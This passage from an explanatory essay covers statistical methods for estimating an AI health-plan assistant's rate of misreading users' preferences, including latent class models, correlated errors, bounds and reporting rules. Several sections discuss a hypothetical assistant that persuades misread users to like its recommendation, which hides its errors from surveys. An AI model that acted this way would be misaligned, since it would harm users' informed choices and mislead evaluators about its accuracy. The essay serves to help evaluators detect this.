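Error rates of 80% and 60% also satisfy both equations. In that case the letter would contradict the assistant for 85% of the users whose preferences the assistant had inferred correctly and 15% of those whose preferences it had inferred wrongly. The evaluator can rule out these rates only by assuming that people's answers are better than chance, an assumption the retest correction also required.

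The table shows the average counts that the true rates would produce, but real counts vary. Regret is too weak a measure to give a precise answer in a small study. With 1,000 users per version, sampling error alone would leave the estimate for the current version anywhere from about 5% to 35%. With 10,000 per version, the range would be about 15% to 25%.

Random assignment matters because it makes equal accuracy plausible. Suppose the evaluator had instead compared two regions, and a flu outbreak had struck the one with the 40% error rate. Among users there whose preferences the system had inferred correctly, the outbreak raised the regret rate from 10% to 20%. The counts for that region would be 154, 276, 126 and 444. The same calculation would then give error rates of 33% and 67%, neither of which would look impossible.

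### Users who were persuaded

Now suppose that half of the misread users in each group have come to like the plan the assistant recommended. These users answer the letter and the regret survey just as users whom the assistant read correctly do. The assistant still misread them by our standard, which is the user's informed preference on the day of the choice.

The older version's counts become 80, 210, 80 and 630, the same counts that the current version produced when it misread 20% of its users and persuaded nobody. The model therefore estimates an error rate of 20% for the older version, when the true rate is 40%, and 10% for the current version, when the true rate is 20%. A more sophisticated calculation would not help, because either situation can produce the same table.

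The model also overstates the letter's sensitivity. It still puts it at 85%, but the letter now flags only half of all misread users, 85% of those who were not persuaded and 15% of those who were.

Persuasion breaks the assumption of independent errors, because both measures tend to miss a persuaded user. A test of fit, which compares the observed counts with those the model predicts, cannot detect this here, because the model has six unknowns for six independent counts and so fits perfectly. Adding ten more surveys would make a test possible, but the model would still fit if persuaded users answered all of them like users whose preferences the system inferred correctly.

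A milder version of the problem can be nearly as hard to notice. Some users may be only half persuaded and form a third hidden group that answers differently from the other two. Schofield, Maze and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of latent class models for diagnostic testing*, studied extra hidden groups using tests for leptospirosis, a bacterial infection, in Tanzania. They found that such a group could badly bias the estimates of a two-class model, and that tests of fit would not routinely detect it.

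In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated 504,000 data sets with four tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients. A model that assumed independence usually overstated the sensitivity of those two tests, by a median of 9 points, and understated how common the disease was. Persuaded users cause errors in the same direction. The model's 95% ranges for the two sensitivities contained the true values only about 18% of the time, and about 5% of the time in the data sets with 5,000 patients, because more data narrowed the ranges without correcting the estimates.

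Overall checks of fit found a problem in 65–74% of the data sets. But checks for which tests were related picked the right pair only 10–12% of the time, and wrongly picked the two unrelated tests in about half or more of the data sets. Okkaoglu and colleagues explain that the model tends to distort its other estimates to match the pair that agrees most. That is usually the related pair, so the poor fit appears elsewhere. An evaluator who dropped whichever measure seemed to fit badly might well drop a good one.

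### Agreement for the wrong reason

Shared errors can also make an assistant look worse than it is. Suppose nobody is persuaded, but 5% of users in each group contradict the assistant in the letter and report regret whether or not it misread them. The model counts this extra agreement between the measures as evidence of misinference, so it estimates error rates of 32% and 49% for the two groups instead of 20% and 40%.

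*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) argues that researchers should measure several traits, each by several methods, and compare the correlations. A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with measures of the same trait that use different methods. It has discriminant validity if it does not agree too closely with measures of other traits, particularly those that use the same method.

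They gave an example from a 1934 study of schoolchildren, in which classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty had a correlation of 0.74 (1 is a perfect match and 0 means no link). But the courtesy ratings had a correlation of only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings seem to have mostly reflected whether classmates thought well of a child in general. A researcher who had seen only the 0.74 might have concluded that courteous children are usually honest.

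For the health plans, convergent validity means that mismatch and regret should be correlated. With the current version the correlation is only 0.20, even though both measures work exactly as described, because regret misses most misread users. A low correlation is therefore weak evidence against either measure. The discriminant check is more useful here, and the evaluator could run it by asking users an unrelated question, such as whether the company's letters are easy to read. If the users who complain about the letters are also much more likely to have a mismatch and report regret, a general readiness to complain probably explains some of the agreement between the two measures.

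Campbell and Fiske regarded independence as a matter of degree. Asking the same question twice uses nearly the same method, so agreement mostly shows that the answers are reliable. Agreement between a survey answer and the user's next choice of plan is much better evidence, because fewer things could cause the same error in both.

AI judges can look more independent than they are. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged 1,000 items with known answers. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The average correlation between two judges was 0.39, so the usual formula for the number of independent votes gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding these nine judges to the letter and the survey would therefore be like adding roughly two independent measures.

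### Measures with different causes of error

Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, advise researchers to choose measures that err for different reasons, even if some are less accurate. They suggest using models from different companies, or adding human annotators who cannot see the other labels. If two measures are bound to share errors, the researcher can treat them as one measure, as long as at least three independent groups of measures remain. The statistical model can also account for known causes of shared errors, such as how difficult a text is. For health plans, it would account for whether the user passed the comprehension question about the deductible.

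With three measures, the evaluator needs only one group of users. The model then has seven unknowns, and the eight possible combinations of flags supply seven independent counts, leaving none to test the model. With four measures, there are six more independent counts than unknowns. Egami and Shin suggest estimating the error rate from different sets of three measures and checking whether the results agree. They warn that agreement would not prove independence, and a persuaded user could affect every set in the same way.

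To detect persuasion, the evaluator needs a measure that persuasion cannot affect, and the best candidate is an informed answer recorded before the assistant says anything. In the example with persuasion, these early answers contradict the current version's inferences for 29% of users, while the later letter contradicts them for only 22%. If both measures are right 85% of the time, correcting for their mistakes gives an estimated error rate of 20% from the early answers and 10% from the letter. For the older version, the estimates are 40% from the early answers and 20% from the letter.

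A control group that answers both times but gets no recommendation would show how many users changed their minds for other reasons. The early answers still need to be checked with the comprehension question about the deductible.

The evaluator could also measure persuasion directly by making some recommendations at random. Suppose that 64% of users who are recommended the expensive plan at random later say they wanted the expensive plan, compared with 29% of those who are recommended the cheap one. The two groups had the same mix of preferences at the start, so the recommendation caused the 35-point gap. If answers are right 85% of the time, the gap would be 70 points if everyone who got the wrong recommendation were persuaded, and zero if nobody were. A 35-point gap is half of that, so about half of them must have been persuaded. The evaluator can then double the model's 10% and 20% to get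 back to 20% and 40%.

This assumes that users whom the assistant misreads are as easy to persuade as users who get a wrong recommendation by chance. The misread users may be easier to persuade, because the assistant can argue from things they told it. A company also shouldn't let anyone buy insurance based on a recommendation chosen by coin toss. It could run the experiment with volunteers and tell them how it chose the recommendation before they buy anything.

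Medical researchers can often also use a definitive test on a few patients. According to a National Institutes of Health summary, Albert and Dodd found that it is nearly impossible to tell from the data which tests share errors, but that verifying even a small percentage of cases makes the estimates much less sensitive to this. For preferences, the nearest substitute may be long interviews with a random sample of users, informed by what they wrote before the recommendation, but these would have errors too.

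### Bounds instead of a single figure

If the evaluator cannot defend the independence assumption, another option is to report a range. The 2022 paper *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* calls the assumption generally untenable in medicine and works out what researchers can conclude about a test's accuracy without it.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, ask the same question about AI models that label text. If the models' errors can be related in any way and nothing outside the data limits them, the share of positive cases could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, no matter how many models label each text. Assuming that positive cases are at least as likely as negative ones to get a positive label does not narrow this range, because the labels could still be useless.

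An outside limit on even one kind of error helps a good deal. Suppose the evaluator is confident that the letter wrongly flags at most 15% of correctly read users. The letter flags 29% of all users. Even if it caught every misread user, correctly read users could not account for all of these flags, so

error rate ≥ (0.29 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.15) = 16.5%.

Persuasion cannot make this lower bound wrong, because it only hides misread users. But the limit on false alarms needs good evidence, because the bound falls to about 11% if the letter might wrongly flag as many as 20% of correctly read users.

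An upper bound requires a limit on the share of misread users the letter misses. If it detects at least half of them, the error rate is at most 0.29 / 0.50, or 58%. The range of 16.5% to 58% is wide, but it includes the true error rate both for an assistant that misread 20% of users and persuaded none, and for one that misread 40% and persuaded half of them.

The evaluator can sometimes narrow such a range by recording which measures flagged each user, not just how many. When Chen and colleagues applied their method to three named AI models labelling toxic text, using each model's accuracy made the range about half as wide as using only the number of positive votes.

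### When the assumptions decide the answer

*Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) shows how much an untestable assumption can matter, using data on patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. Of 2,676 patients, 1,650 died after doctors withdrew life support, so nobody can know whether they would have recovered. A developer training a model to predict recovery has to decide how to handle these patients in the training data.

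Schoeffer and colleagues tried ten methods that a developer could plausibly defend. One left these patients out of the training data. Another assumed that the doctors had been right and that none of the patients would have recovered. Others used the opinions of a panel of 38 experts. Each of 1,428 patients had been assessed separately by three of them. These methods included taking the average opinion, taking the most optimistic one, and using only the cases where the experts agreed.

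The ten models performed almost equally well on patients whose outcomes were known. They scored between 0.921 and 0.927 on the usual measure for this kind of prediction, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They differed greatly on patients whose outcomes nobody could know. Doctors often consider withdrawing life support when the chance of recovery is 1% or less. The model trained on the assumption that the doctors had been right put 52% of the patients with unknown outcomes at or below that threshold, while the model trained on the most optimistic expert's judgments put 0.6% there.

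For 323 patients, about one in five, at least one model put the chance of recovery at 1% or less while another put it above 10%. The model based on the most optimistic expert gave one patient a chance of over 70%, while a model based on similar patients gave the same patient under 5%. For another patient, the two models' predictions were the other way round, so the disagreement wasn't simply due to some models being more optimistic than others.

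An evaluator of the health-plan assistant could end up in the same position. Several methods of estimating the error rate might perform equally well on volunteers with planted preferences but give different estimates for customers who were persuaded, never replied or had no settled preference. The evaluator could not use the volunteer results to choose between those estimates.

### Reporting a misinference rate

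Medical journals already have rules for reporting this kind of work. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists what any study of a diagnostic test's accuracy should include. *Accuracy of Tests for Diagnosis of Animal Tuberculosis* describes STARD-BLCM, an extension of the list for studies that use latent class models because they have no perfect test.

A latent class model finds whatever its measures have in common, which may not be what the researcher meant to measure. *Evaluation of the sensitivity and specificity of three diagnostic tests*, a study of a bacterial infection in cattle and buffaloes, handles this well by defining "infected" to fit its tests. Two of the tests detect the bacterium's DNA and the third detects antibodies, so the study defines "infected" as having at any time carried the bacterium long enough to produce a detectable immune response. In the persuasion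 example, the hidden class is users the assistant misread who still wanted the other plan when we asked, rather than all users it misread. Defining the class this way in a report would at least avoid misleading readers.

For the health-plan assistant, an honest report would include the following.

| What to state | Health-plan example |
|---|---|
| The standard, with its date | The plan the user would have wanted on the day she chose, knowing the terms and the odds |
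| Whom the rate covers | All users randomly assigned to each version, with the number who did not reply and the number with no clear preference |
| What each measure detects, and when | The letter: which plan she says she would have wanted, a few weeks later. The survey: whether she regrets her plan at the end of the year |
| The full counts | Both flags, each flag alone and neither, for each version |
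| Where the accuracy figures come from | Estimated from these users, or taken from a retest or an experiment |
| What could fool more than one measure | Persuasion, misunderstanding the deductible, a readiness to complain |
| The uncertainty | The range from sampling error, and separately the range from changing the assumptions |

The evaluator should report separate ranges for sampling error and doubtful assumptions, because surveying more users reduces only sampling error. For persuasion, the evaluator can give the error rate under several assumptions. The error rate from the current version's original counts is 20% if the assistant persuaded none of the users it misread, 27% if it persuaded a quarter of them, and 40% if it persuaded half.

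The evaluator should choose the measures and main assumptions before seeing the counts, since otherwise a company could try several and publish the lowest rate. An evaluator with no evidence about persuasion would do better to publish the 29% as the share of users whose later answers contradicted the assistant, not as an error rate.
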